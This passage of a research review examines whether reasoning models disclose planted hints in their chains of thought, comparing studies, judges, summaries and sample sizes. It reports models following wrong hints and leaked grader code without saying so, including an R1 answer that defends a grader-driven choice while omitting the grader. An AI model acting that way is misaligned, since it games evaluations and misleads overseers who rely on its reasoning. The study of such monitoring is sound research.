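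All thirty models followed wrong hints at least some of the time. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the two in the original study, but still far more often than "hardly ever". The decline has not been steady, since Claude Fable 5, one of the newest, followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model in the test. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models followed them at least as often as the Claude models did. Almost every model followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on MMLU, plausibly because a model is less confident in its own answer when the question is hard.

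The results for Sonnet 4.5 show that Anthropic's statement was only partly right. A user's wrong opinion had almost no effect, so a researcher who tried only that hint could reasonably have concluded that the test was no longer useful. But the visual marker changed the model's answers on 24 per cent of eligible questions, so a pool of some 3,000 questions probably supplies hundreds of usable cases. Leaked grader code had a far larger effect than any other hint. This counts against the argument that the models now behave too well to test, because answering to satisfy a grader is close to the misbehaviour that the test was meant to provoke.

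The author expected Anthropic to correct the cards once the replication was public. The October 2025 version of the Sonnet 4.5 card lists one change, to an author's name in a footnote. That version predates the replication, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic later revised the passage on faithfulness.

The replication's author designed nearly all of the experiments, and an automated research scaffold, a program that directs AI models through a research task, ran them. The scaffold also wrote the judge's instructions, because the original study had not published its own, and proposed comparing the R1 results with those of other replications. It made mistakes that the author had to catch. It initially left out GPQA and told the judge to lean towards "unfaithful" when unsure, although correcting this instruction usually changed the results by less than 1 per cent. The author spent about 28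 hours on the project over three weeks, mostly on the write-up, and was around 85 per cent confident that all the basic conclusions were accurate. One reason for caution was that the replication did not match the earlier R1 figures. The author rated the project's rigour as similar to, or slightly below, that of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

So the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but recent models probably do still follow hints. Every model tested did, and for Sonnet 4.5 the finding holds on just the three hints that Anthropic released ready to run.

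### Wrong hints and correct hints

The replication's most consistent result was that all thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 did so for every type of hint, although it almost never disclosed the earlier-answer hint, whether it was right or wrong.

Cornish and Rogers (2025) had already found a more extreme version of this in R1. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they gave the model 445 logic puzzles, some with hints they classed as harmful and some with helpful ones. R1 explicitly acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6 per cent of cases but reported fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful hints. These may not be faithfulness rates in the sense used so far, because a model can acknowledge a hint and then reject it.

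Part of the gap in the replication comes from missed questions that the models would have got right on a second attempt without a hint. When asked its missed questions again with no hint, Sonnet 4.5 answered about 15 per cent correctly, and Opus 4.1 answered about 31 per cent correctly. Sampling without randomness would not fix this, and Anthropic's interface doesn't allow it when Claude's extended thinking is on. The author therefore asked the model each missed question five times in total without a hint and dropped any it got right at least once, which removed around 41 per cent of them. The median gap fell from 34 points to 19.

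A question that the model gets right one time in ten would pass the filter more than half the time, so some answers that didn't depend on the hint must remain. The judge's standard also contributes to the gap. When a hint is correct, a model can mention it and then give a sound argument for the same answer, and the judge may decide that the chain didn't depend on the hint. Counting any mention as disclosure reduced the median gap to about 21 points. The author made these two adjustments separately, and together they might reduce the gap to less than 19 points.

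Small samples are another weakness. Apart from Sonnet 4.5, which missed 238 MMLU questions, the models had only 14 to 63 eligible MMLU questions for correct hints, and 11 to 83 from GPQA, too few to rank the models by how well they disclose correct hints. Small samples are less likely to explain the gap, which runs in the same direction in thirty models and remains in all thirty after either adjustment.

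Cornish and Rogers also have evidence that helpful hints affect R1's reasoning, even though its chains rarely mention them. R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint. If it had ignored these hints, it would have had no obvious reason to check less.

A likely explanation for the asymmetry is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own work, so it is hard for the model to write down a switch to the hinted answer without saying what prompted it. When the hint is correct, there are good arguments for the hinted answer. The model can stop searching as soon as it finds one, and the finished chain reads like an ordinary solution.

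The mix of correct and wrong hints in a study affects how to interpret every overall rate in the literature. Young used only wrong hints, which should raise his figures relative to a study that uses both. Undisclosed correct hints also matter to an overseer because, although they don't make the answer wrong, they can make a model look more capable than it is. If a model passed an exam using leaked grader code and wrote a plausible derivation each time, anyone who relied on its chains of thought to confirm that it had earned its score would be misled.

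### The newest closed models

Disclosure fell sharply among OpenAI's models, from GPT-5, which was fairly faithful according to the replication, to the newest GPT-5.6 models, which rarely disclosed the hints they followed. The GPT-5.6 models also followed wrong hints more often than most models in the test, so undisclosed influence was common in absolute terms. The six open-weight reasoning models had the highest disclosure rates.

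For eighteen of the thirty models, however, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning, not the raw chains. OpenAI and Google return only summaries, as does Anthropic for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic summarizes only the small minority of thought processes that exceed a certain length.

The text derived from a raw chain can omit much of what the chain contains. In one of the replication's transcripts, R1 considers an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. In its raw chain, R1 repeatedly concludes that doctors should respect her refusal, and notes several times that the leaked grader code accepts a different option, a court-appointed guardian. R1 then gives the guardian as its answer, and in its visible response it defends that choice as prudent and never mentions the grader.

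Young found the same pattern on a large scale. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the raw reasoning traces but in only about 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and written to address the user's question, so they omit much of the reasoning anyway. The keyword search also counts mentions of the hint that played no part in the decision. A summary of the reasoning may keep more than an answer does, but his figures show how much the disclosure rate can depend on which text the judge reads.

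The fall in disclosure from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 therefore has at least two possible causes. The newer models may write less about the hints they use, or OpenAI's summaries may have become less likely to include such remarks. Outsiders can't tell which, because they see only the summaries. OpenAI can tell, and it runs monitorability tests on its own models. The same problem affects any comparison of closed models with open ones. If a small open model discloses more than a GPT model, the reason may be that researchers can read its full chain of thought. Summarization is less of a problem when comparing disclosure of wrong and correct hints, since the same summarizer handles both kinds of chain.

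*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a separate study of eleven models from six families, also found that a recent GPT model, GPT-5.5, was the most likely to conceal a simple cue when its answer followed one, after correction for a baseline. The models ranked differently on how often they followed cues. GPT-5.5 was only moderately inclined to follow them, while Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often but was in the middle for concealment.

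The same study compared simple cues with hints that a model can use only after some computation. The rate at which models followed hints without disclosing them was well above baseline for simple hints but close to baseline for complex ones. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* follows up on earlier work on Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues, who found unfaithful reasoning mostly on easy tasks. The hints in the tests by Chen and colleagues are mostly easy, since they give the model an option letter that it can adopt without writing anything down. Low disclosure rates on those hints may therefore exaggerate how much a model could hide when the hidden influence requires more computation. The evidence for that is still limited, because models seldom follow complex hints and researchers therefore have few chances to see whether they would disclose them.

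## How often do distilled and small reasoning models disclose them?

When the hint is a professor's opinion, small reasoning models disclose it in roughly a third to three fifths of the cases where they follow it, a rate similar to that of much larger models. For other hints, the rate ranges from zero to about 75 per cent. The evidence comes from studies that barely overlap. Young tested small models alongside the full R1, but none of his twelve models is a distillation of R1. The tests of the distillations did not include R1 or any closed model for comparison.

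### Small and large models under the same hints

Young chose twelve models to cover a wide range of sizes and training methods. The smallest are OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B is larger but uses only 3 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. All twelve received the same 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond. The six hints for each question all pointed to the same wrong option.

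The table breaks down the 10,276 switched answers and gives the percentage whose chains of thought Claude Sonnet 4 judged to depend on the hint.

| Model | Parameters | All five text hints | Professor | Earlier answer | Metadata | Grader | Unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685B (37B active) | 89.9 | 67.1 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B (5.1B active) | 84.9 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 85.0 | 96.0 | 82.3 |
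| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32B | 81.0 | 78.4 | 42.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 92.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196B (11B active) | 75.3 | 48.0 | 13.9 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B active) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 31.0 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 87.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230B (10B active) | 73.1 | 68.2 | 34.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 68.3 | 24.2 | 55.6 | 88.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21B (3B active) | 62.8 | 62.5 | 29.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
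| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9B | 60.9 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 74.8 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7B | 56.9 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 56.3 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 39.7 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| All twelve, pooled | | 69.7 | 53.9 | 35.5 | 69.9 | 77.7 | 79.4 |

The two smallest models disclosed 57 and 61 per cent of the hints they followed, compared with 85 and 90 per cent for the two highest-scoring models. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. QwQ-32B did no better than OLMo-3-7B-Think, and Young found no strong linear relationship between faithfulness and active parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked second, uses fewer parameters per token than either of the two smallest models.

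Part of the gap comes from differences in which hints the models followed. GPT-OSS-120B reaches 84.9 per cent because most of the hints it followed were kinds it readily discloses. If all five kinds count equally, its rate drops to 65.1 per cent while Nemotron-Nano-9B's stays at 61.0, which shrinks the gap between them from 24 points to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale also drops, to 74.6 per cent, but still has the highest rate. The small models fall behind mainly on the grader and unauthorized-access hints, which they disclosed about 60 per cent of the time. They disclosed the professor's opinion at close to the average rate for the twelve models, and Nemotron-Nano-9B disclosed the earlier-answer hint more often than any other model.

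Models disclosed the earlier-answer and professor's-opinion hints least. Young had expected the metadata and grader hints to come last, because he thought subtle hints would be harder to notice and acknowledge. He suggests that admitting to deference conflicts with what models have learned about reasoning independently, whereas safety training may encourage them to comment on stolen answers and gamed graders. The wording of his hints could also explain some of this pattern. The earlier-answer hint includes a reminder to reason independently, so a model that openly deferred in its chain of thought would be going against the prompt. The stolen-answer hint includes an instruction to use the answer, which a compliant model can mention.

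The scoring may also have understated how often the small models disclose hints. Young does not correct for chance, and a weak model probably changes its answers by accident more often than a strong one. Without hints, OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 49.2 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 88.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. If a fifth of OLMo-3-7B-Think's switches were accidental, its corrected disclosure rate could be as high as 71 per cent instead of 57.

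Another problem is that the judge read at most 8,000 characters of each chain, taken from the beginning and the end. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains in the study, with a median of 3,818 tokens, or perhaps 15,000 characters, so the judge probably missed nearly half of a typical chain. GPT-OSS-120B's median was 951 tokens, which fits within the limit. But truncation is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote chains almost as long and still scored 81 per cent.

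The choice of judge matters more. Under Young's other scoring method, the keyword rule backed by a panel of models, the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think scores higher than OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 80.2 per cent against 71.9. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, with 98.9 per cent. These changes are hard to reconcile with Young's statement that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods, although both methods put DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale near the top and Nemotron-Nano-9B, QwQ-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash near the bottom.

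The disagreement is largest for the professor hint, which 97.3 per cent of chains disclose according to the keyword method and 53.9 per cent according to Sonnet. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, a companion paper on the same 10,276 cases, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture.

The smallest models also followed fewer hints. On average across the six kinds of hint, hints moved Nemotron-Nano-9B to the target answer in 24.9 per cent of runs and OLMo-3-7B-Think in 26.3 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for R1. Multiplying these rates by the share of undisclosed cases shows that Nemotron-Nano-9B and R1 each followed a hint without disclosing it in about 10 per cent of runs, even though R1 has the higher faithfulness rate.

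### Cue tests on the R1 distillations

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three of the six R1 distillations alongside QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and three conventional models. They used 1,221 commonsense questions and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, each with a professor cue and a metadata cue. In one metadata prompt, a tag gives "mildred's coffee shop" as the answer to a question about which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee in.

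GPT-4.1 judged the chains of thought and had to cite exact passages as evidence that the model had used the cue. The scores below are percentages and include the original correction for chance.

| Model | Type | Professor, commonsense | Professor, science | Metadata, commonsense | Metadata, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
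| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B | RL-trained | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | RL-trained | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Conventional | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Conventional | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Conventional | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Distilled models and RL-trained models both disclose the professor cue about 41 per cent of the time on average. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model disclosed it as often as models more than four times its size.

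The conventional models, by contrast, almost never disclosed either cue. Chua and Evans found the same difference between large reasoning models and conventional ones, and it evidently persists after distillation. Since the R1 distillations had no reinforcement learning of their own, they seem to have learned disclosure along with R1's style. R1's chains of thought tend to comment on whatever is in the prompt, so a model trained to imitate them will sometimes mention the professor cue.

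The two small distillations disclosed the metadata cue in 0 to 7 per cent of cases, while the RL-trained models disclosed it in 33 to 72 per cent. The small models may have followed the tag without mentioning it in their chains of thought, or the tag may have barely affected them, in which case most of their switches to the tagged answer happened by chance and there was little influence to disclose. These explanations are difficult to separate because the paper does not report how many switched answers each score is based on. A near-zero score for one cue is therefore weak evidence that small distilled models conceal what influences their answers, particularly when the same models disclose the other cue at a normal rate.

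R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B provide a better comparison because they are the same size. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that they also have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B still disclosed the metadata cue nearly twice as often. This suggests that training is a cause of the difference, though not necessarily reinforcement learning, since the two models also learned from different data.

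All of these scores may be somewhat too low. Lewis-Lim and colleagues chose the cued option at random, so some cues pointed to the right answer, and the chance correction fails in those cases. The underestimate is probably larger for weaker models, because they miss more questions.

### Eight cues on smaller models

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six distilled models. Three are R1 distillations, including the smallest R1 distillation in any of these tests, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The other three are Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 30 billion parameters, distilled from the Qwen3 flagships. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and ethics, and eight kinds of cue pointed to wrong answers.

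Yang and colleagues do not calculate a faithfulness rate in the usual sense. Their verbalization rate, $V$, is the share of all cued runs in which the model mentions using the cue, including runs in which it kept its original answer. They combine this with $I$, the share of runs in which the cue changed the answer, to get a score for undisclosed influence:

$$\text{scheming} = (1 - V) \times I.$$

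The name suggests intent, which the score can't measure. The multiplication is also accurate only if a model mentions the cue equally often whether or not the cue changes its answer. Suppose a cue changes 20 per cent of answers and the model mentions it in half of all runs. The score is 10 per cent, but the real share of runs with an undisclosed switch could be anywhere from zero, if the model mentions the cue every time it switches, to 20 per cent, if it never does.

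Within a model family, larger models kept their original answers more often, but the follow rate (the share of answers that moved to the cued option) fell only from about 27 to about 20 per cent with size. When a cue was present, the smaller models wrote shorter chains of thought and the larger ones wrote longer ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that small models use the cue as a shortcut while larger ones do more checking.

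The unauthorized-access hint was an exception to the trend in follow rates. On the ethics questions, the larger Qwen3-14B followed it in 82.1 per cent of responses, compared with 66.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

Yang and colleagues also report that their models readily acknowledged and corrected a wrong answer planted as their own, but often concealed their reliance on unauthorized access. Young found that models disclosed unauthorized access most often and the planted answer least. The models and the wording differ, but differences in scoring alone could explain much of the conflict. Acknowledging a planted answer and then rejecting it raises $V$, but Young would exclude the case because the model did not follow the hint. A cue that changes many answers can also get a high scheming score even if models usually mention it. For example, a cue that a model follows on 80 per cent of questions and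 mentions in 80 per cent of runs scores 16 per cent, slightly higher than the 15 per cent for a cue that it follows on 15 per cent of questions and never mentions.

Researchers cite Xiong and colleagues alongside hint tests, because they cover four R1 distillations with 7 to 32 billion parameters. But their experiment changes the chain of thought instead of the prompt, so it measures whether a model relies on its chain of thought, not whether it discloses a hint. They insert a false step, such as one that reassigns the labels of the answer options, and let the model continue from there. The model passes if it explicitly rejects the step and keeps its conclusion, or if it accepts the step and changes its conclusion to match. On GPQA, the average pass rate rises from 45.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter distillation to 57.8 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter one, and QwQ-32B gets 58.1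 per cent.

### Distillations, R1 and closed models

No published study appears to have tested the R1 distillations, the full R1 and a closed model using the same hints and the same judge. Chua and Evans tested R1 and a closed Gemini model but no distillations. Young tested R1 but no closed model. Lewis-Lim et al. and Yang et al. tested distillations but neither R1 nor a closed model.

Young and Lewis-Lim and colleagues both tested QwQ-32B, which allows a rough indirect comparison between the distillations and R1. In Young's data, QwQ-32B disclosed the professor hint at a rate of 64.9 per cent, close to R1's 62.1 per cent. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study, the distillations matched QwQ-32B on the professor cue. If both results hold across different questions and judges, the distillations disclose a professor's opinion about as often as R1 does.

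For metadata hints, the same reasoning suggests a large gap between R1 and its distillations. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B disclosed the cue little more than half as often as QwQ-32B, and the smaller distillations disclosed it even less often. In Young's study, QwQ-32B disclosed it 56.5 per cent of the time and R1 70.9 per cent. This comparison is fragile, partly because Young tested an updated release, R1-0528, rather than the version used to make the distillations. But it suggests that whether distilled models are less faithful than R1 depends on the hint.

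Comparisons between small models and closed ones are weaker. The six open-weight reasoning models had the highest disclosure rates in the thirty-model replication of Anthropic's test, whose author fixed each of them to a single named hosting provider and checked every response against the requested model. These precautions, which Young does not report taking, make a change of host a less likely explanation for the high rates, but many of the closed models' rates still come from summaries of their reasoning.

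*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* also tests open and closed models with the same hints but does not name any R1 distillation. It uses 60 questions per model that the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that a switch to the wrong answer is less likely to be a guess. With simple hints, GPT-OSS-120B gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint only 3 percentage points more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points.

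Summaries may account for part of that difference too, because researchers can read GPT-OSS-120B's raw chains but only summaries of GPT-5.5's. In Young's keyword search, 93.0 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's chains mentioned the hint, but none of its answers did.

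## Why does DeepSeek-R1 score 39 per cent in one study and 75 per cent in another?

Most of the difference probably comes from the judge. Several groups have tested R1, so it is the nearest thing these studies have to a control. When their figures for it disagree, a difference in the tests is the first explanation to consider.

| Study | Hints | Judge | R1's rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues at Anthropic | Six types | Language model, instructions unpublished | 39 |
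| Chua and Evans | Professor only | Language model, strict instructions | 59 |
| Young | Five text hints | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 |
| Young, same transcripts | Five text hints | Keyword rule, then a panel of models | 94.8 |

The 59 per cent is for the professor cue alone. It is close to the 62.1 per cent that Young found for his own professor hint, though he used different questions and a different judge. Young suggests three causes for the gap of about 36 points between 39 and 74.8 per cent: his hints were more explicit, the hosted copy of R1 may have changed, and the two judges applied different criteria.

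### The wording and the copy of the model

The thirty-model replication used wording close to Anthropic's original and, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, still found a rate for R1 close to Young's. A high rate therefore does not require explicit wording, though explicit wording may have raised Young's rate.

A difference between copies of the model is harder to rule out. Young used the updated release R1-0528, and hosting companies sometimes run models at reduced numerical precision, which can change their behaviour. The replication used a host that serves R1 at the precision in which DeepSeek released it, then reran some of the questions with a second host. The two hosts' results agreed within noise on every type of hint, so a faulty copy at either host is unlikely. But this check doesn't cover the copy Anthropic used in early 2025, when hosts may have been less consistent.

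The two studies differed in more than the judge. R1 followed wrong hints far less often in the replication than Anthropic had reported, and the replication's author could not explain why. A judge can't affect the follow rate, which depends only on the answers the model picks. The cause could be the host, the release or the sampling. Anthropic had turned off the randomness in R1's word choice, but when the replication's author tried the same setting, the outputs still varied a lot from run to run.

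### Two judges on the same transcripts

The strongest evidence about the judge comes from a check in which the replication's author had two models judge the same R1 transcripts. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, produced a rate close to Anthropic's 39 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged the transcripts to be far more faithful. Since the hints and R1's text were identical, the judge alone can produce a gap of roughly the size in question. The choice of judge also mattered more than correcting an early instruction to lean towards "unfaithful", which moved even Claude 3 Opus's results by only about 4 per cent.

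The two judges often agreed that a chain mentioned the hint but disagreed about whether the answer depended on it. In the case of the 87-year-old who refuses insulin, Opus 4.8 counted R1's chain as disclosing the leaked grader code because R1's own arguments pointed to a different option. Claude 3 Opus did not, because the chain also argued against relying on the code. In another case, R1 switched back and forth between two options and wrote that it would go with the one the user preferred. Only Opus 4.8 counted that chain as disclosing the hint.

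Opus 4.8 seems right about both of these chains, but it is not always the more lenient judge. In a question on contract law, R1 worked through the relevant rule, reached the correct answer, and added that it should align with the answer in the metadata. Claude 3 Opus passed this chain, but Opus 4.8 failed it on the grounds that R1 would have reached that answer without the metadata. Three examples are too few to show which judge is more accurate overall, and nobody has labelled the transcripts by hand.

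The match between Claude 3 Opus and the published 39 per cent could also be partly luck. The author chose that model because it was from the right period, but Young describes Anthropic's judge as based on Sonnet. The two studies also scored different sets of switched answers, since their follow rates differ for unexplained reasons. Still, no other possible cause has comparable evidence.

### Judges can reorder the models

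If a stricter judge lowered every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between small and large models would still hold. Chua and Evans found something like this when they tried different instructions for their judge. The absolute rates changed similarly for reasoning models and conventional ones.

Young's companion study gives more reason for caution when comparing reasoning models with one another. In it, Sonnet classes 69.7 per cent of the chains as faithful and the keyword method classes 82.6 per cent of the same chains as faithful, a difference of 12.9 points. (Young also reports 74.4 per cent for the keyword rule alone, but that figure is doubtful because his breakdown by hint type implies about 82.) The difference between the two methods is 20 points for R1 and ranges from 2.6 to 30.6 points across individual models.

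Young measures agreement between the two methods with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each passed chains at its usual rate regardless of their content. For the professor hint, the keyword method passes 97.3 per cent of chains and Sonnet 53.9 per cent, so $p_e = 0.973 \times 0.539 + 0.027 \times 0.461 \approx 0.537$. They agree on 56.5 per cent of chains, barely more than chance would produce, which gives a kappa of 0.06.

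| Hint | Cases | Passed only by keyword method | Passed only by Sonnet | Agreement (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 2,034 | 883 | 2 | 56.5 | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 267 | 52 | 50.9 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 151 | 297 | 70.7 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 313 | 230 | 80.8 | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 432 | 141 | 82.3 | 0.35 |

When the keyword rule and Sonnet disagree over the professor, the rule almost always passes the chain and Sonnet fails it. In Young's example, the chain mentions the professor's choice of B, analyses the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The keyword rule passes it because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet fails it because it presents the answer as the model's own work. Sonnet's verdict is more useful to an overseer who wants to know what drove the answer. The model had chosen a different answer without the professor, so it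 is doubtful that it reached B independently.

Sonnet can also be too lenient. In one of Young's metadata examples, the chain mentions only that option D fits "the expected format", and Sonnet counts this as a reference to the metadata tag. Loose readings like this may partly explain why metadata is the only hint for which Sonnet's rate is higher.

Models differ in how often they mention a hint without admitting that they relied on it, so the choice of judge can change their ranking. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh under Sonnet to first under the keyword method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only twelve models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very close.

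Young recommends scoring every set of transcripts with at least two judges and publishing the range. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Sonnet judged all 10,276 cases for \$48.99.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and answers

A judge assesses only the text it receives, which may be the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, the final answer, or some combination. In the thirty-model replication, the judge read both R1's reasoning and its visible response.

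Young's keyword search found the hint about three times as often in chains as in answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) breaks down the mentions across 10,506 hint-following cases. The hint was mentioned in both the chain and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the chain in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. When the raw chain is available, searching the answer as well therefore adds almost nothing.

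Models differ widely in how often they mention the hint in their chains but omit it from their answers, and this difference alone could decide a comparison between them. R1 mentioned the hint in 95.5 per cent of its chains and 72.5 per cent of its answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it almost as often in its chains but never in its answers, so a researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that R1 was far more candid.

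These percentages are rough. Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases, but his list also includes everyday words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent". A chain containing "consistent with the second law of thermodynamics" would count as mentioning the earlier-answer hint. Chains are usually much longer than answers and so more likely to contain these words by chance, which means the real gap between chains and answers may be smaller. It is unlikely to disappear, because the professor hint has more distinctive keywords and was still mentioned in the chain but not the answer in 38.7 per cent of cases.

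For the closed models that return only summaries, the missing quantity is how often a disclosure survives summarization. Suppose the raw chains disclose the hint at rate $D$, and the summary keeps a disclosure with probability $s$ and never invents one. The measured rate is then

$$M = D \times s.$$

A measured rate of 20 per cent could come from a model that discloses 20 per cent of hints and a summarizer that keeps every disclosure, or from a model that discloses 80 per cent and a summarizer that keeps a quarter of its disclosures. Outsiders don't know $s$, and it may change when the company updates its summarizer. A high rate from summaries is therefore good evidence that the raw chains disclose the hint, but a low rate is weak evidence that they don't.

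Researchers could roughly estimate $s$ by having a language model summarize R1's raw chains, then scoring the chains and the summaries with the same judge. That would show how much a typical summary loses, but OpenAI's and Google's summaries may lose more or less.

### The mix of hints

The mix of hints that a model follows can move its overall rate a long way. Suppose that two models both disclose 80 per cent of the grader hints they follow and 35 per cent of the earlier-answer hints. In the first model, 90 per cent of the followed hints are grader hints. In the second, the split is even. Their overall rates are

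$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 35 = 75.5$$

$$0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 35 = 57.5.$$

The 18-point difference comes only from which hints changed the models' answers. The mix of hints can also reverse a ranking. If the first model disclosed the two hints 75 and 30 per cent of the time, less often than the second model in both cases, its overall rate would still be higher, at 70.5 per cent.

R1's disclosure rate depends heavily on which hints are used. In Young's data, R1 disclosed 31.0 per cent of the earlier-answer hints it followed and 87.8 per cent of the unauthorized-access hints it followed. A researcher could get almost any rate between those two from the same transcripts by choosing which hints to include. Weighting all five types of hint equally lowers R1's overall rate from 74.8 per cent to 66.6 per cent.

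Comparing models one hint at a time avoids the problem, as does giving each hint the same weight for every model. Both methods are more sensitive to small samples, because hints that rarely change an answer leave few cases to score.

### Sampling error

If a model follows a hint in $n$ cases and discloses it in a share $p$ of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

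With 50 cases and a measured rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 64 per cent. The margin on the difference between two such models is larger, about 20 points, because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 cases per model, that margin falls to about 10 points.

Samples of around 50 are common. Young's study is one of the largest, but the earlier-answer hint changed only 650 answers across twelve models, an average of 54 per model. If R1 and OLMo-3-7B-Think each had about that many cases, the difference between their scores on that hint, 31.0 and 25.0 per cent, could be due to chance.

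The overall rates are more precise. R1's 74.8 per cent is based on 1,193 cases, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 points if the cases are independent. They aren't fully independent, because up to five of them can come from the same question with the same wrong option as the target. In the worst case, where a question's chains either all disclose the hint or all omit it, the margin would be about 5.5 points. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference between 39 and 74.8 per cent, or the 20 points between Young's two methods. Correcting for chance adds some uncertainty, because researchers also have to estimate the number of accidental switches.

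### How large a gap has to be

DeepSeek-R1's score differs by 36 points between the two studies, so when the scores for a small model and a frontier model come from different papers, a gap of less than about 40 points is no evidence that the models differ. Even a larger gap would be hard to interpret if the papers used different hints.

Within one study that uses the same hint and has the same judge read raw chains, the threshold depends mostly on sample size. It is about 20 points with 50 hint-following answers per model and about 10 with 200. A second judge should also rank the models in the same order, because a large sample does not correct a judge's bias.

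R1's lead over the two smallest models in Young's study passes some of these tests. R1 scores higher than both OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B under Sonnet and under the keyword method. Under Sonnet, it leads Nemotron-Nano-9B by 14 points overall but by less than 6 when all five hints count equally, which is about the size of the sampling error if both models had a typical number of cases for each hint. Its lead over OLMo-3-7B-Think shrinks from 18 points to 13, which is still more than sampling error would produce. But the smaller model probably changes its answers by accident more often, and that could account for much of the remaining lead.

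Chua and Evans compared R1 directly with its distillations, though they discuss the results only briefly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama distillation disclosed the professor cue 48 per cent of the time, against R1's 59, and the black-square cue 9 per cent of the time, against R1's 25. Distinguishing the 11-point gap on the professor cue from sampling error would require about 160 hint-following answers from each model, but the 16-point gap on the black square would require only about 40. The margin of error that Chua and Evans give for R1 on another cue suggests a sample of around 90. If the samples for these two cues were similar, the professor result is compatible with no difference between the models, but the distilled model probably does disclose the black square less often than R1. Chua and Evans also observed that the smaller distillations tended to be less faithful.

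## Do distilled models depend on their written reasoning more than other models do?

Several experiments show that the R1 distillations use their chains of thought to reach their answers. It is much less certain that they depend on this reasoning more than other reasoning models do, and the figure people usually cite for a large difference is probably inflated.

Researchers measure a model's reliance on its written reasoning in three main ways. They compare the answer it gives before reasoning with the one it gives afterwards, track its confidence in the final answer step by step, or insert false reasoning and see whether the answer follows it.

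### Answers before and after the chain

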